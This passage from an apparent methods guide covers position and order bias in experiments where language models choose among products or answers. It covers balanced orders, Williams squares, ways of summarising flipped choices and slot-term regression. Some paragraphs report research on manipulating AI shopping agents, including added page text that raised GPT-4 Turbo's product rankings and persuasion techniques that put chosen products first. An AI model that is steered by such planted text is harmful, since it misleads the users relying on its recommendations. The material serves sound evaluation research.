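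A model's choices can depend heavily on slot in one task and not in another. Llama-3.1-8B showed the strongest slot effect in the shopping experiment but was among the models least affected by order in the portfolio experiment. There, it split its choices between identical portfolios about 58% to 42%, while GPT-4o almost always picked the same slot. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering raised its slot advantage in the portfolio experiment from 0.17 to 2.63 log-odds. Buchanan and Foster also found that the advantage can change with the options. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.30 in favour of the first slot on one set of pairs and 0.97 in favour of the second on another, so a constant b is only an approximation.

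The format of the listings can also hide an effect. Buecheler and colleagues showed a vision model a screenshot of two products side by side and tested whether a more attractive photograph of one, the target, would influence the model's choice. At equal prices the model chose the first product in every trial. The target came first in half the trials, so its share was 50% regardless of its photograph. Raising the price of one product changed some choices, so the model could evidently read the listings. When it rated the photographs one at a time, it gave the improved ones slightly higher scores. The 50% share therefore could not show that the photographs had no influence.

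When an agent reads a long page, a 50% share may also mean that the model did not use the cue, as can happen with passages in the middle of a long input.

### One price for two slots

In the two-option model, the price-equivalent has a different value in each slot, (d + b)/λ when the target is first and (d − b)/λ when it is second. The balanced figure, d/λ, is exactly halfway between them. Real price-equivalents do not always behave so neatly. For headphones, in percent of the price:

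| Cue | GPT-4o, target first | GPT-4o, second | GPT-4o, balanced | Jev, target first | Jev, second | Jev, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 buyers | 22.8 | 20.4 | 21.4 | over 26 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by experts | 25.7 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Over 10,000 buyers | 16.2 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Printed serial number | 7.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 or less | 0.2 |
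| Only a few left | 6.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 or less | 0.3 |

With GPT-4o, the balanced figure for each of the three strongest cues is within half a percentage point of the average of the other two figures. For the scarcity cue, however, the price-equivalents of 6.1% and 0.9% average 3.5%, while the balanced figure is 1.6%.

The discrepancy arises because Buecheler and colleagues average the choice shares at each price and then find where that average falls to 50%. They do not average the two prices. With the scarce product in the second slot, its share collapsed as soon as it cost more. With the product in the first slot, its share fell slowly. If it won every first-slot trial at equal price, interpolating the published figures gives approximately these shares:

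| Premium | Target first | Target second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 2% | 76% | 1% | 39% |

The average falls below 50% before the premium reaches 2%. Once the model almost never chooses the target in the second slot, the average cannot be much above 50%, even if the model always chooses the target in the first slot. The balanced figure therefore depends mostly on the slot where the cue fails sooner, and the 6.1% has little effect on it.

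Psychologists meet a similar difficulty when people choose between two things presented one after the other. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* discusses tasks where a person must say which of two intervals contained a signal. If the person favours one interval, each interval has its own response curve, and the person seems more sensitive than they are when the signal is in the favoured one. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* notes that when people compare two durations, the order of presentation can shift the point at which they choose each one half the time, so the durations may not seem equal at that point.

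Jev's results differ much more between slots. The best-seller sentence with 10,000 buyers offset a premium of 10.3% when the target came first and 1.2% when it came second. At premiums between those two, Jev usually chose the best-seller in the first slot and rejected it in the second. Averaged over both orders, the best-seller's share therefore stayed near 50% over a wide range of prices, and the balanced price-equivalent of 2.0% is close to where that range begins. This figure doesn't show that Jev is indifferent at a 2% premium, or that the sentence is worth little in both slots.

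Buecheler and colleagues describe Jev's cue effects as appearing mostly in the first slot. In the earlier example of "A popular choice.", however, all of the effect came from the second slot, because the first-slot share had no room to rise at equal price. As the price rises, the first-slot share can fall, and the cue keeps it from falling.

Jev chose the first product 60.1% of the time overall, close to GPT-4o's 56.3%, but these rates reveal little about how differently the two models respond. Jev also does not always favour the first slot. In one study in *JEV versus LLMs*, it leaned slightly towards the second item, although Jev's developer reports a lean towards the first.

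### What else affects the price

Price-equivalents remove the ceiling and, in the simple model, the shrinkage, but they depend on price sensitivity, which varies widely between models. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the expensive one in 1% of trials and Nova Micro in 44%. Nova Micro also kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price of its rival, but it hardly reacts to price, so this does not mean that the sentence is worth over $130 to it. Claude Sonnet chose the expert-recommended headphones in 75% of trials at equal price but abandoned them at a premium of 1.6%, probably because it is so sensitive to price.

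Buecheler and colleagues therefore advise against ranking models by price-equivalent alone. They also leave Llama-3.1-8B out of their model comparisons, which makes sense because they could not measure its response to most cues. But their conclusions apply only to models that engage with the task, and someone who shops with Llama-3.1-8B will mostly get the item listed first.

Small price-equivalents are also imprecise. The researchers tested no premium between 0% and 2%, so they estimated values in that range, including the 1.0% for GPT-4o's first slot, by drawing a straight line between the results at those two premiums. They treat anything below 3% as too small to measure reliably.

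The small number of products is a more serious limit. Each category has only six pairs, and repeating trials on those six does little to show how a model would respond to a seventh. For the best-seller sentence, GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 10.0% for one headphone pair to more than 26% for another. Averaging over products can also distort the result in the same way as averaging over slots. Claude Sonnet's overall price-equivalent for that sentence is 1.8%, but the median of its six pairs is 10.0%, because the pairs on which it switched early pulled down the average share.

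Wording and format also affect the measured price-equivalent. With GPT-4o, it ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across twelve truthful rewrites of one product description, all containing the same facts and cues. Jev's price-equivalent for the best-seller sentence rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when the researchers gave it the listings as structured data instead of ordinary text.

Finally, every trial offered just two options, both electrical goods for the home or personal use. In a longer list, a premium might lead the model to choose any of several rivals, and a 50% share would no longer be the balance point. With ten equal products, the target's share without a cue is 10%, so a researcher would have to raise the target's price until its share returned to 10%.

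## Randomised and balanced orders

Two products can appear in only two orders, so an experimenter can run both. The target then fills each slot equally often, and the experimenter can measure the position effect by comparing the two orders, which is impossible with only one. *JEV versus LLMs* tested Jev in both orders, but the earlier studies it repeated had run their models in only one. If one of those models picked the first item in 60% of trials, it may have leaned towards the first slot, or the stronger items may have come first more often. Jev's item scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982, so the second order made little difference to its final results.

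### Choosing orders for a longer list

Ten products have 3,628,800 possible orders. At one trial per second, running each order once would take six weeks, and running each with and without a cue would take twelve. Testing every order is practical for four items, which have 24 orders, and perhaps for five, which have 120, but longer lists require choosing a subset of orders to test.

The simplest method is to shuffle the items randomly for each trial. This requires no planning, and each item is equally likely to appear in any slot and next to any other item, but a particular set of trials may still be unbalanced.

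*Rotation* moves the first item to the end of the list each time, which guarantees some balance. The left-hand column below shows the result for four products, and the right-hand column shows a *Williams design*, which also uses four orders.

| Order | Rotation | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

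Both are *Latin squares*, in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row is an order and each column is a position in that order, so every product comes first once, second once, and so on. A Latin square for ten products has ten orders.

Rotation does not balance which product comes directly before which. In the left-hand square, A comes directly before B in three of the four orders, and B never comes directly before A. If A is so overpriced that whatever comes right after it looks like a bargain, only B benefits, and it does so in three orders. In the Williams design, each product comes directly before every other product exactly once. The Williams design also contains the reverse of each of its orders, so each product comes somewhere before each of the others in exactly half of them.

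Williams published these designs in 1949 for experiments in which one treatment may still have an effect when the next begins. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) explains that an even number of items needs one square and an odd number needs two, so five items take ten orders. For ten numbered items, the first order in the square is 1, 2, 10, 3, 9, 4, 8, 5, 7, 6. Each later order adds one to every number in the previous order, with 10 becoming 1, until there are ten orders. A function in the R package crossdes can also build these squares. *edibble* (2023), which describes a tool for planning experiments, uses that function to recreate a study in which people rated Japanese compositions in orders from three such squares.

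| Design | 4 items | 5 items | 10 items | What it balances exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffles | Any number | Any number | Any number | Nothing |
| Rotation | 4 orders | 5 | 10 | Slots |
| Williams design | 4 | 10 | 10 | Slots and immediate neighbours |
| All permutations | 24 | 120 | 3,628,800 | Every feature of the order |

*Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) compared such designs on six-option multiple-choice questions, using six orders per question for each design. An average over six random orders still contained 16% to 17% of the variance that order causes, close to the one-sixth that sampling theory predicts. With a Williams design, 2.0% to 6.6% remained across seven models. The paper also reports that rotation misses 5% to 14% of order effects and a Williams design misses 2% to 9%. Rotation therefore provides most of the benefit, and for an even number of items a Williams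 design improves on it without extra trials.

Balanced designs can also use randomisation. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) analyses a design that repeats a Williams square several times and randomly reassigns the items to its letters each time. This randomises whatever the square leaves unbalanced, such as which two products appear together at the top of the list. An experiment with a single target can be simpler, because only the target's slot has to be balanced. The experimenter can put the target in each slot equally often and shuffle the other items.

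*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) shows how many runs a balanced design can require. It offered sixteen models ten approaches to therapy for each of 15 case descriptions, a task with no uniquely correct answer. The approaches appeared in ten orders from a Williams square, each run three times, which made 30 runs per model for each case and 7,200 in total. Every model received the same orders for every case, so differences between models could not come from differences in order.

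### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing the order of answers spreads the effect of a model's preference for a slot across the answers, but does not remove the preference. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models responded to 2,182 dilemmas by choosing among ten answers, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. The orders came from an almost perfectly balanced Latin square, so each answer appeared first about equally often. When a model chose the answer for Confucian Asia, that answer was in the first slot 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if slots made no difference. Nine of the ten answers showed a similar excess. The paper credits the Latin square with keeping position bias low, but the square only keeps the models' preference for the first slot from favouring any one answer.

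Researchers therefore need to record the slots and check for a slot preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) treats choices that average close to 50–50 as uninterpretable until the researcher has ruled out that the slot is driving the model's choices. It reports a measure of slot-driven choice alongside every balanced score.

A design can also be less balanced than intended. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 12 of the 24 possible orders of four answers and states that each type of answer appears equally often in each position. In the 12 orders it lists, this is true only of the correct answer and one of the wrong ones. The egocentric answer, which is the error under study, comes first six times and never last, while another wrong answer comes last six times and never first. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to make the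 egocentric error half the time. The paper reports that position had little effect on its results, so the imbalance may have done no harm, but counting how often each type of answer appears in each position would have revealed it.

### Chance imbalance in small experiments

If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide the order in each of 24 trials, the target will come first 12 times on average. In about 31% of such experiments, however, it will come first 15 or more times, or nine or fewer.

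For the earlier model that picks the first of two equal products 65% of the time, an imbalance of three shifts the target's expected share by

0.30 × 3/24 = 3.75 percentage points.

If separate coin tosses set the order for trials with and without the cue, the resulting errors can add up. If the target comes first in 15 of 24 trials with the cue and nine of 24 without it, a cue that does nothing appears to have an effect of 7.5 points.

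Balancing removes this error, but the model's choices also vary for other reasons. The table shows the standard deviation of the target's share over 24 independent trials, when the two products are equal and neither has a cue:

| How often the model picks the first of two equals | Shift from an imbalance of three | Standard deviation, coin-flip orders | Standard deviation, balanced orders |
|---|---|---|---|
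| 65% | 3.75 points | 10.2 points | 9.7 points |
| 88% | 9.5 points | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 97% | 11.75 points | 10.2 points | 3.5 points |

With a mild slot preference, balancing barely reduces the noise, and the experiment mainly needs more trials. With a strong preference, most of the noise comes from the order, and balancing removes about two thirds of the standard deviation. Balancing takes no extra trials, so there is little reason to leave the order of two items to chance.

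Longer lists make chance imbalance more likely. If an experimenter shuffles ten products ten times, there is a 35% chance that the target never comes first. The chance that it fills every slot exactly once, as it would under rotation, is about one in 2,800.

### Balancing each comparison

An experiment can balance order overall and still give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the target comes first in all 12 trials with the cue and second in all 12 trials without it. The target appears in each position 12 times, but this is the worst case described earlier, with an error of 30 points. Order has to be balanced within every *cell*, meaning each combination of conditions being compared. Buecheler and colleagues did this for every cue, product pair and price.

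A stricter control uses the same orders with and without the cue, as Kumar and Lakkaraju did with their random shuffles. An uneven mix of orders then cannot create a false effect, but it can still make the result unrepresentative. If the target comes first in most of the orders, the experiment mainly measures how the cue works in the first slot.

The choice of target matters too, because a cue may help a little-known product more than a famous one. The most thorough solution is to make every product the target in turn. For ten products in ten orders, this takes 110 trials, with 100 for the cue (each product in each order) and 10 without it (one per order). The ten targets can share the trials without a cue because each of those trials shows what happens to all ten products. Running separate trials without the cue for each target would bring the total to 200.

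Labels need their own control if the model might prefer a name such as "Option A". An experimenter can cross the two orders of a pair with the two ways of assigning the labels, which makes four versions. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) similarly presents two questions in both orders and swaps which answer each letter stands for. For a long list, the experimenter can shuffle the labels separately from the items in each trial, which requires no extra trials.

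Each additional factor multiplies the number of versions. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that varied five features of a prompt in two ways each, giving 32 versions. GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the researchers could remove the bias only by averaging over all 32. Thirty-two versions are manageable, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, had up to 134,400 combinations of language, wording and other settings before counting the questions and models. It sampled 300 of them, spread evenly over the values of each setting. Such a sample can estimate an average and, roughly, each setting's influence, but it reveals much less about how the settings interact.

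### Added text moves the other items

A cue changes where some items are in the text, even when every item keeps its slot. Suppose ten listings are each 100 tokens long and a cue adds 20 tokens to the third. The listings after it now start 20 tokens later, and the two before it are 20 tokens further from the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Models can respond to distance as well as slot, so some of the cue's apparent effect could come from this displacement.

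A difference of 20 tokens in a thousand is unlikely to matter much, but rewriting a whole text can add many more. When asked to make product listings rank higher in *E-GEO*, GPT-4.1 lengthened them by about 170 words on average, while GPT-5 shortened them by about 14.

The experimenter compares two versions of the target, one with the cue and one with a neutral control sentence that has the same number of tokens. The target is then the same length in both versions, and the other items stay in the same places.

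Even neutral text can affect a model's choice. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measured how marketing language in a tool's description affects whether models choose the tool. Across four models, superlatives raised the choice rate 35 points above an even split, claims about popularity raised it 12 points, and neutral text raised it only 2 points. But for DeepSeek, neutral text added 9 points and claims about popularity added 11. Most of the apparent effect of popularity claims on DeepSeek may therefore have come from simply adding text. This breakdown by model was exploratory, so the small difference between 9 and 11 points may not be reliable.

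It is also hard to find a sentence that is neutral in a near-tie. In the study by Buecheler and colleagues, the sentence about a printed serial number swayed GPT-4o so strongly at equal price that, with this sentence as the control, the best-seller sentence would appear to add just one point. The serial-number sentence otherwise looks like good filler, since it is about as long as the best-seller sentence and gives little reason to buy.

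A better arrangement is to end every listing with a neutral sentence as long as the cue, then replace the target's neutral sentence with the cue. The rest of the text stays in the same position, and no product stands out for having an extra sentence. The researcher can also run trials without any added sentences to measure the effect of the neutral ones. However, the added sentences make the listings longer and less natural.

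Matching length is harder when the experiment rewrites a whole description. *E-GEO* instead checked whether longer rewrites gained more places, and found a correlation near zero across about 70,000 results. This is reassuring, but weaker evidence than a direct control, because longer rewrites also differ in content, and worse writing could have offset a benefit from the extra length.

### Separating the name, the document and the slot

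Randomisation can also separate influences other than order. A famous brand may rank highly because the model knows its name or because its web page is persuasive. Ordinary rankings can't separate these causes because the name and the page always appear together. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated them by pairing names and pages at random.

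Researchers collected web pages for eight products in each of 50 categories, from shampoo to lawn mowers. GPT-3.5 Turbo then replaced the product names in the pages with those of other products, keeping the rest of the text. In each trial, the researchers paired the eight names with the eight documents at random and shuffled the pairs. A model recommended all eight products, and the product it mentioned first scored 8, the next 7, and so on. The researchers ran 80 trials in each category.

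With tablets, for example, GPT-4 Turbo ranked the Chuwi tablet lowest when each product had its own page. In the mixed trials, the text from Chuwi's page ranked poorly under almost any name, while the Samsung name ranked highly with every text except Chuwi's. This suggests that the Chuwi tablet ranked low at least partly because of its page.

To compare the three influences, Pfrommer and colleagues calculated an *F-statistic* for each:

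F = variation between groups / variation within groups.

To test the effect of slot, the researchers grouped the scores by the eight positions in the input. F is about 1 if slots make no difference, since the group averages then differ only by chance, and it is large if products in early slots score much higher. The researchers calculated F in the same way for scores grouped by product name and by document.

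The results differed considerably between models. GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on product names and very little on documents. Llama 3 70B also relied heavily on names, but it used documents more than the other models, and the balance between the two varied sharply between categories. For Mixtral 8x22, input position had a very large effect, with a median F of about 127, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation in scores for a category with 640 scores. All the models tended to favour products earlier in the input, despite an instruction in the prompt to mention the best products first.

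These results are for models from 2024, but the design remains useful. It also shows that a model that responds weakly to ordinary text may still respond strongly to manipulation. The researchers took the lowest-ranked product in each category and added text to its page to manipulate the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo then raised those products by an average of 5.0 points on the eight-point scale. The F-statistic for documents measures how much the differences among normal product pages matter, so it doesn't measure the effect of a page that tells the model what to recommend.

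Random pairing has the same weakness as random order. In 80 trials, each name appears with each document ten times on average, but the count varies by about three in either direction. A *Graeco-Latin square*, which combines two Latin squares, could balance name, document and slot exactly. In eight trials, every name and every document would appear once in each slot, and every name would appear once with each document. Ten such squares would take the same 80 trials.

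### How three benchmarks handle order

Recent benchmarks of product ranking differ in how much they control. GEO-Bench, by Nimase and colleagues, compares methods of promoting products, and *E-GEO* studies rewritten Amazon listings. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, by Alhamoud, presents FramingBench, which tests 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research on seven models. The paper's abstract reports that one technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases, but does not mention item order.

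| | GEO-Bench (2026) | *E-GEO* (2025) | FramingBench (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Every item in turn, 729 in total | One item drawn at random for each of 2,000 queries | A chosen product; the abstract does not say how it was chosen |
| Order of items | Ten random shuffles of each list | No mention of shuffling | The abstract does not say |
| Same order before and after the edit | Yes, the same ten | Same ten products; does not say whether the order stays the same | The abstract does not say |
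| Labels | Numbers that follow the slots | Numbers from 1 to 10; no separate shuffling mentioned | The abstract does not say |
| Control for added length | None described | No filler, but a check of whether length predicts gains | The abstract does not say |

GEO-Bench has the most thorough controls of the three. Its main weakness is that it chooses the ten orders at random, so a given target in a ten-item list has a 35% chance of never coming first, as calculated above. Rotation would have avoided this with the same number of trials. Using the same orders before and after the edit prevents the imbalance from creating a false effect, and averaging over hundreds of targets evens out much of what remains.

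The fivefold difference between evaluation scripts mentioned earlier came from StealthRank's texts. Their average gain fell from 25% of the distance between last place and first to 5% when Nimase and colleagues scored them with the benchmark's procedure. That procedure added the ten shuffles, but it also changed the prompt's format and the query's wording. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from shuffling the order.

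Even without shuffling, *E-GEO* balances the target's position by drawing the target at random. The target should be in each of the ten slots for about 200 of the 2,000 queries, so the average gain is not the gain of a product that always starts last. However, the selection step returns the ten products in the order the search system found them. If nothing rearranges them later, products in low slots may be poorer matches, as in the Amazon searches used to test CORE. Repeating some of the tests with different random seeds and temperature settings changed the average gains by at most 0.17 places, but these repeats did not change the order of the products.

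FramingBench's 76%, like CORE's success rates, is hard to interpret without a measured baseline. The abstract gives neither the baseline nor the product's position, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the gains in the other two benchmarks.

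## Analysing results from different orders

An experiment that shows the target in every slot produces a separate choice share for each slot. Researchers usually want a single number, but different ways of combining the shares can give very different results.

### Choosing the weights

Write s₁ for the target's choice share when it comes first, s₂ for its share when it comes second, and so on up to the last slot, K. A pooled share is a weighted sum,

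share = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where the weights add up to one. A balanced experiment gives every slot the same weight, 1/K, and so estimates the average over equally likely slots. To predict the effect on a particular platform, a researcher would instead set each weight to the fraction of visits in which the platform shows the target in that slot. Susceptibility is then the weighted sum with the cue minus the weighted sum without it.

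The choice between the two sets of weights can change which cue appears stronger. Suppose a model picks the first of two equally good products 80% of the time. Cue A helps mostly when the target is second, while cue B helps more when the target is first. The platform in the last column shows the target first in 80% of visits.

| | Target first | Target second | Equal weights | Platform's weights |
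|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without a cue | 80% | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Share with cue A | 84% | 50% | 67% | 77% |
| Share with cue B | 96% | 30% | 63% | 83% |
| Gain from cue A | 4 points | 30 points | 17 points | 9 points |
| Gain from cue B | 16 points | 10 points | 13 points | 15 points |

Cue A has the larger effect when all orders are weighted equally, and cue B does when orders are weighted by how often they occur on the platform. Both results are correct, but the second is more relevant to a seller whose product is usually at the top of the page.

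Buecheler and colleagues call the weights a "presentation policy" and treat them as part of the definition of what they measure. Jev's price-equivalent for the best-seller sentence is 10.3% with all the weight on the first slot and 1.2% with all of it on the second.

Weighting positions equally is a sensible default for comparing cues or models, because it does not depend on one platform's ranking, which may change. Platform weights are better for forecasting, but applying them to shuffled trials may not be enough. On a real page, the first product is often also the best match, so the target competes with different products in different slots. It is safer to run the platform's actual orders as well.

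Using realistic orders can also change what an experiment measures. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied whether agents follow one another's choices of songs. In two conditions, each agent saw the titles in its own random order, so a preference for early positions could not favour any one song. In the "strong influence" condition, the titles were listed in order of popularity. The paper acknowledges that position bias, rather than the displayed recommendation counts, may have caused part of the concentration on a few songs. A list ordered by popularity is suitable for studying how a chart affects agents, but it cannot isolate the effect of the counts.

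*Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI distorts people's messages, deliberately used a realistic order, listing survey answers from positive to negative as most questionnaires do. It treated any resulting position effect as part of real-world communication. Reversing the answers raised the measured rate only from 0.570 to 0.584, so order mattered little in this study.

### Three summaries of the same trials

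Even with equal weights, researchers can summarise the results in different ways. A researcher might run many pairs of trials, each with the same two products in both orders. In the two-option model, if the cue adds 1 to the target's log-odds and the first slot adds 2 for whichever product fills it, the target's log-odds are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. Its shares are then 95% and 27%.

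| Summary | Target's share |
|---|---|
| Average the two shares | 61% |
| Discard pairs with an order flip and use the rest | 88% |
| Average the two log-odds and convert back | 73% |

The share would be 73% with no position effect, so only the third method recovers that figure. The 61% figure is still correct for a balanced order, but the 88% figure is harder to justify.

To see where it comes from, write p₁ and p₂ for the target's shares in the two slots. If the trials are independent, the model chooses the target in both orders with probability p₁p₂, which is 26%. It chooses the rival both times with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or 3%. Only 29% of pairs remain after the researcher discards the flips. Among those, the odds of the target winning are

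p₁p₂ / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d).

Discarding flips keeps only the pairs in which the model chooses the same option in both orders. The option favoured by the cue is much more likely to win twice than its rival. The slot advantage b cancels, but the cue's effect d counts twice, so when d = 1 the favoured option's share of the remaining pairs is σ(2) = 88% instead of σ(1) = 73%.

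Even when slots make no difference (b = 0), 39% of pairs flip by chance, and discarding them raises the share from 73% to 88%. A researcher who has only the consistent pairs can correct this by halving the log-odds of the inflated share.

The correction assumes that slot and cue add on the log-odds scale and that the two trials are independent, with the same d and b for every pair. Real products vary, and a model at a low temperature setting (little randomness in its output) may give nearly the same answer every time. Discarding flips then mostly removes the products for which the slot outweighed the content. The remaining share describes the other products and may not apply to the discarded ones.

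The summaries can differ widely in real data. In the comparisons of research proposals by Ebadian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately, and it was right in both orders for 43% of pairs. Among the pairs where it chose the same proposal in both orders, it was right about 81% of the time. Reporting only the last figure would make an order-sensitive judge look quite reliable.

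### When discarding flips is right

The log-odds average is not always the best estimate either. In the earlier example by Laurito and colleagues, the slot decides 80% of trials, and in the rest the model picks machine-written text 90% of the time. Here the three methods perform differently:

| | Slot and cue add in log-odds | Slot decides 80% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average the shares | 61% | 58% |
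| Discard flips | 88% | 91% |
| Average the log-odds | 73% | 77% |
| Share with no position effect | 73% | 90% |

Under the second mechanism, discarding flips gives an estimate within about a point of the right answer, while averaging log-odds gives one that is 13 points too low. If the slot determined the answer on a fixed 80% of items, and the model answered consistently on the rest, discarding flips would give exactly 90%.

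Laurito and colleagues averaged the two orders without correcting for the masking. This was cautious for their main question, because averaging pulls shares towards 50% and so would tend to understate a preference for machine-written text. It is less safe for comparing models or types of text. GPT-4 chose the first item in 73% of the film comparisons but only 47% of the paper comparisons, so position may have masked its preference by different amounts.

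Żatuchin calculated that leaving out items decided by the slot changed the share by 14.5 points on average across 27 runs, and by 42.4 points at most. He recommends recording the slot in every trial and modelling the compression instead of removing those items.

Averaging log-odds also fails when the target wins every trial in a slot, because a share of 100% has infinite log-odds. If the target's true share in the first slot is 95%, it has a 56% chance of winning all 12 trials there. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the wins and the losses. Twelve wins out of 12 then give log-odds of ln(12.5/0.5) = 3.2, close to the true value of 3 in this example. With so few trials, though, the result depends heavily on the adjustment.

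*DIAL* (2026) applies the same idea to many items at once. It gives each item a score and each model judge an order effect, and adds them on the log-odds scale. The judge's corrected preference for item i over item j is then

σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

which leaves out the order effect. The paper also states when this correction is possible. If different item scores could explain the results just as well as an order effect, no analysis can separate the two. This happens, for example, when two products appear in only one order.

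### What an order flip means

Each summary assumes a different reason for flips. Averaging the shares counts a flip as half a choice for each item, which is correct if the model is indifferent between them. Discarding flips assumes that the slot, rather than the model's judgement, determined the choice in those trials. Averaging the log-odds assumes that the model had a preference but the slot had a stronger effect.

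*Utility Engineering* defends the first view. The study asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It then tried to fit each model's answers by assigning every outcome a *utility*, a number that represents how much the model values that outcome. It showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always said "A" counted as split 50–50 between the two outcomes.

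In one example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money both times when the sum was $10,000, and the car both times when the sum was $1,000. The paper concludes that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and expressed this by answering "A". Pooling the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, which the paper calls "strong evidence" that a model is indifferent when its choice flips with the order.

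The better fit is weaker evidence than this suggests. The fitted model has no term for the slot, so any slot effect makes its predictions worse. Pooling the orders would remove much of that error whether the effect came from indifference or bias. The car example shows that GPT-4o's answers depended on the amount, but a model that slightly preferred the car to $3,000, and favoured the first option more strongly, would give the same six answers.

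A large slot effect can almost hide a small preference. If a model favours one option by 0.5 log-odds and one slot by 4, swapping the order would flip its choice on 96% of pairs. Averaged over both orders, it would choose its preferred option 51% of the time, compared with 62% without the slot effect.

One way to test for indifference is to improve one option slightly. If the model values $3,000 and the car exactly equally, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still outputs "A" both times, then either the slot outweighs a small preference or the model has no precise ranking of cash and cars. Buecheler and colleagues ran a similar test with prices. GPT-4o's preference for the first of two identical products disappeared when that product cost about 1% more, which fits a tie-breaker. Llama-3.1-8B's preference persisted even when the first product cost 80% more, which is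 hard to describe as indifference.

Ebadian and colleagues' results are also evidence against indifference as a general explanation for flipped choices, because the models that flipped had usually identified the exact flaw under one of the two orders.

Others have criticised the forced choice itself. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it ranked some countries above others.

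If GPT-4o was indifferent and flips reliably expressed this, its forced answers should have averaged out to equality across both directions, but they did not. However, "No preference" may be a safe answer that the model learned to give to sensitive questions, and it could hide a weak preference. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while the original study fitted utilities to choices between two options, so their result is not a direct test of how that study treated flips.

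*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that each outcome has a single underlying score. Under that assumption, cycles in a model's choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) come only from random noise. The paper finds more structure in the inconsistencies than noise would produce, even with the prompt and order fixed. If this finding holds, correcting for position will not always leave one coherent preference.

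Flips in a model's choice when the order is swapped can reflect indifference in one model and a strong slot preference in another, and some are due to chance. Repeating trials in the same order gives an estimate of how often choices change by chance. In the example with a cue worth 1 and a slot worth 2, choices would differ in 71% of pairs with opposite orders, but in only 24% of pairs with the same order. Without a slot effect, both figures would be 39%.

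### Regression with a slot term

A logistic regression estimates the effects of cue and slot together, and can also test whether they add. For a choice between two products, the equation is

log-odds of choosing the target = β₀ + β₁ × cue + β₂ × slot + β₃ × cue × slot.

The variable *cue* is 1 in trials with the cue and 0 in trials without it, and *slot* is +½ when the target is first and −½ when it is second. With this coding, β₁ is the average of the cue's effects in the two slots, and β₂ is the effect of moving the target from second to first without the cue. In the running example, β₁ is 1, and β₂ is 4 because the move gives the target an advantage of 2 and takes the same advantage away from its rival.

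The last coefficient, β₃, is the *cue-by-slot interaction*. It equals the cue's effect in the first slot minus its effect in the second, so it is zero if the cue adds the same log-odds in both. If a researcher codes the slots as 1 and 0 instead, β₁ is the cue's effect in the second slot only.

Here are the values for cues A and B from the table of platform weights:

| | Effect when first | Effect when second | Average (β₁) | Interaction (β₃) |
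|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 0.27 | 1.39 | 0.83 | −1.11 |
| Cue B | 1.79 | 0.54 | 1.17 | +1.25 |

Cue B has the larger average effect in log-odds, although cue A gained more percentage points with equal weights. Because each cue's effect interacts with slot, neither average describes its cue well. Cue A mainly helps products in bad slots, while cue B mainly helps those already in good slots.

An interaction may also mean that the additive model is wrong. Under the mechanism in Laurito and colleagues' example, a preference for machine-written text adds eight percentage points in each slot, compared with no preference. In log-odds, this appears as an interaction of about +1. Researchers should therefore check the shares in each slot before interpreting β₃.

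Interactions are also harder to estimate than average effects. If the estimates for the two slots are about equally precise, the standard error of their difference is twice that of their average, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes about four times as many trials. Buecheler and colleagues tested a related interaction, between price and slot, for four cues and could not distinguish any of the four interactions from zero. But for the best-seller sentence, the 95% interval for the interaction ran from −8 to 22, while the price slope was roughly −30, so the data could not rule out a considerable difference between slots. Their main estimates do not depend on this regression, since they average the observed shares directly.

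For longer lists, coding the slot as a single number means assuming that each step down the list has the same effect. Using a separate term for each slot avoids this assumption but needs more data, especially if the analysis also allows the cue's effect to differ by slot.

### Repeated trials on a few items

Ordinary regression software treats each trial as independent. But 24 trials with the same two headphones share their brand names, descriptions and price, so their results tend to be similar. Ignoring this makes the confidence interval around an estimate too narrow.

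A standard approximation shows by how much. If each item has m trials and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same item, then

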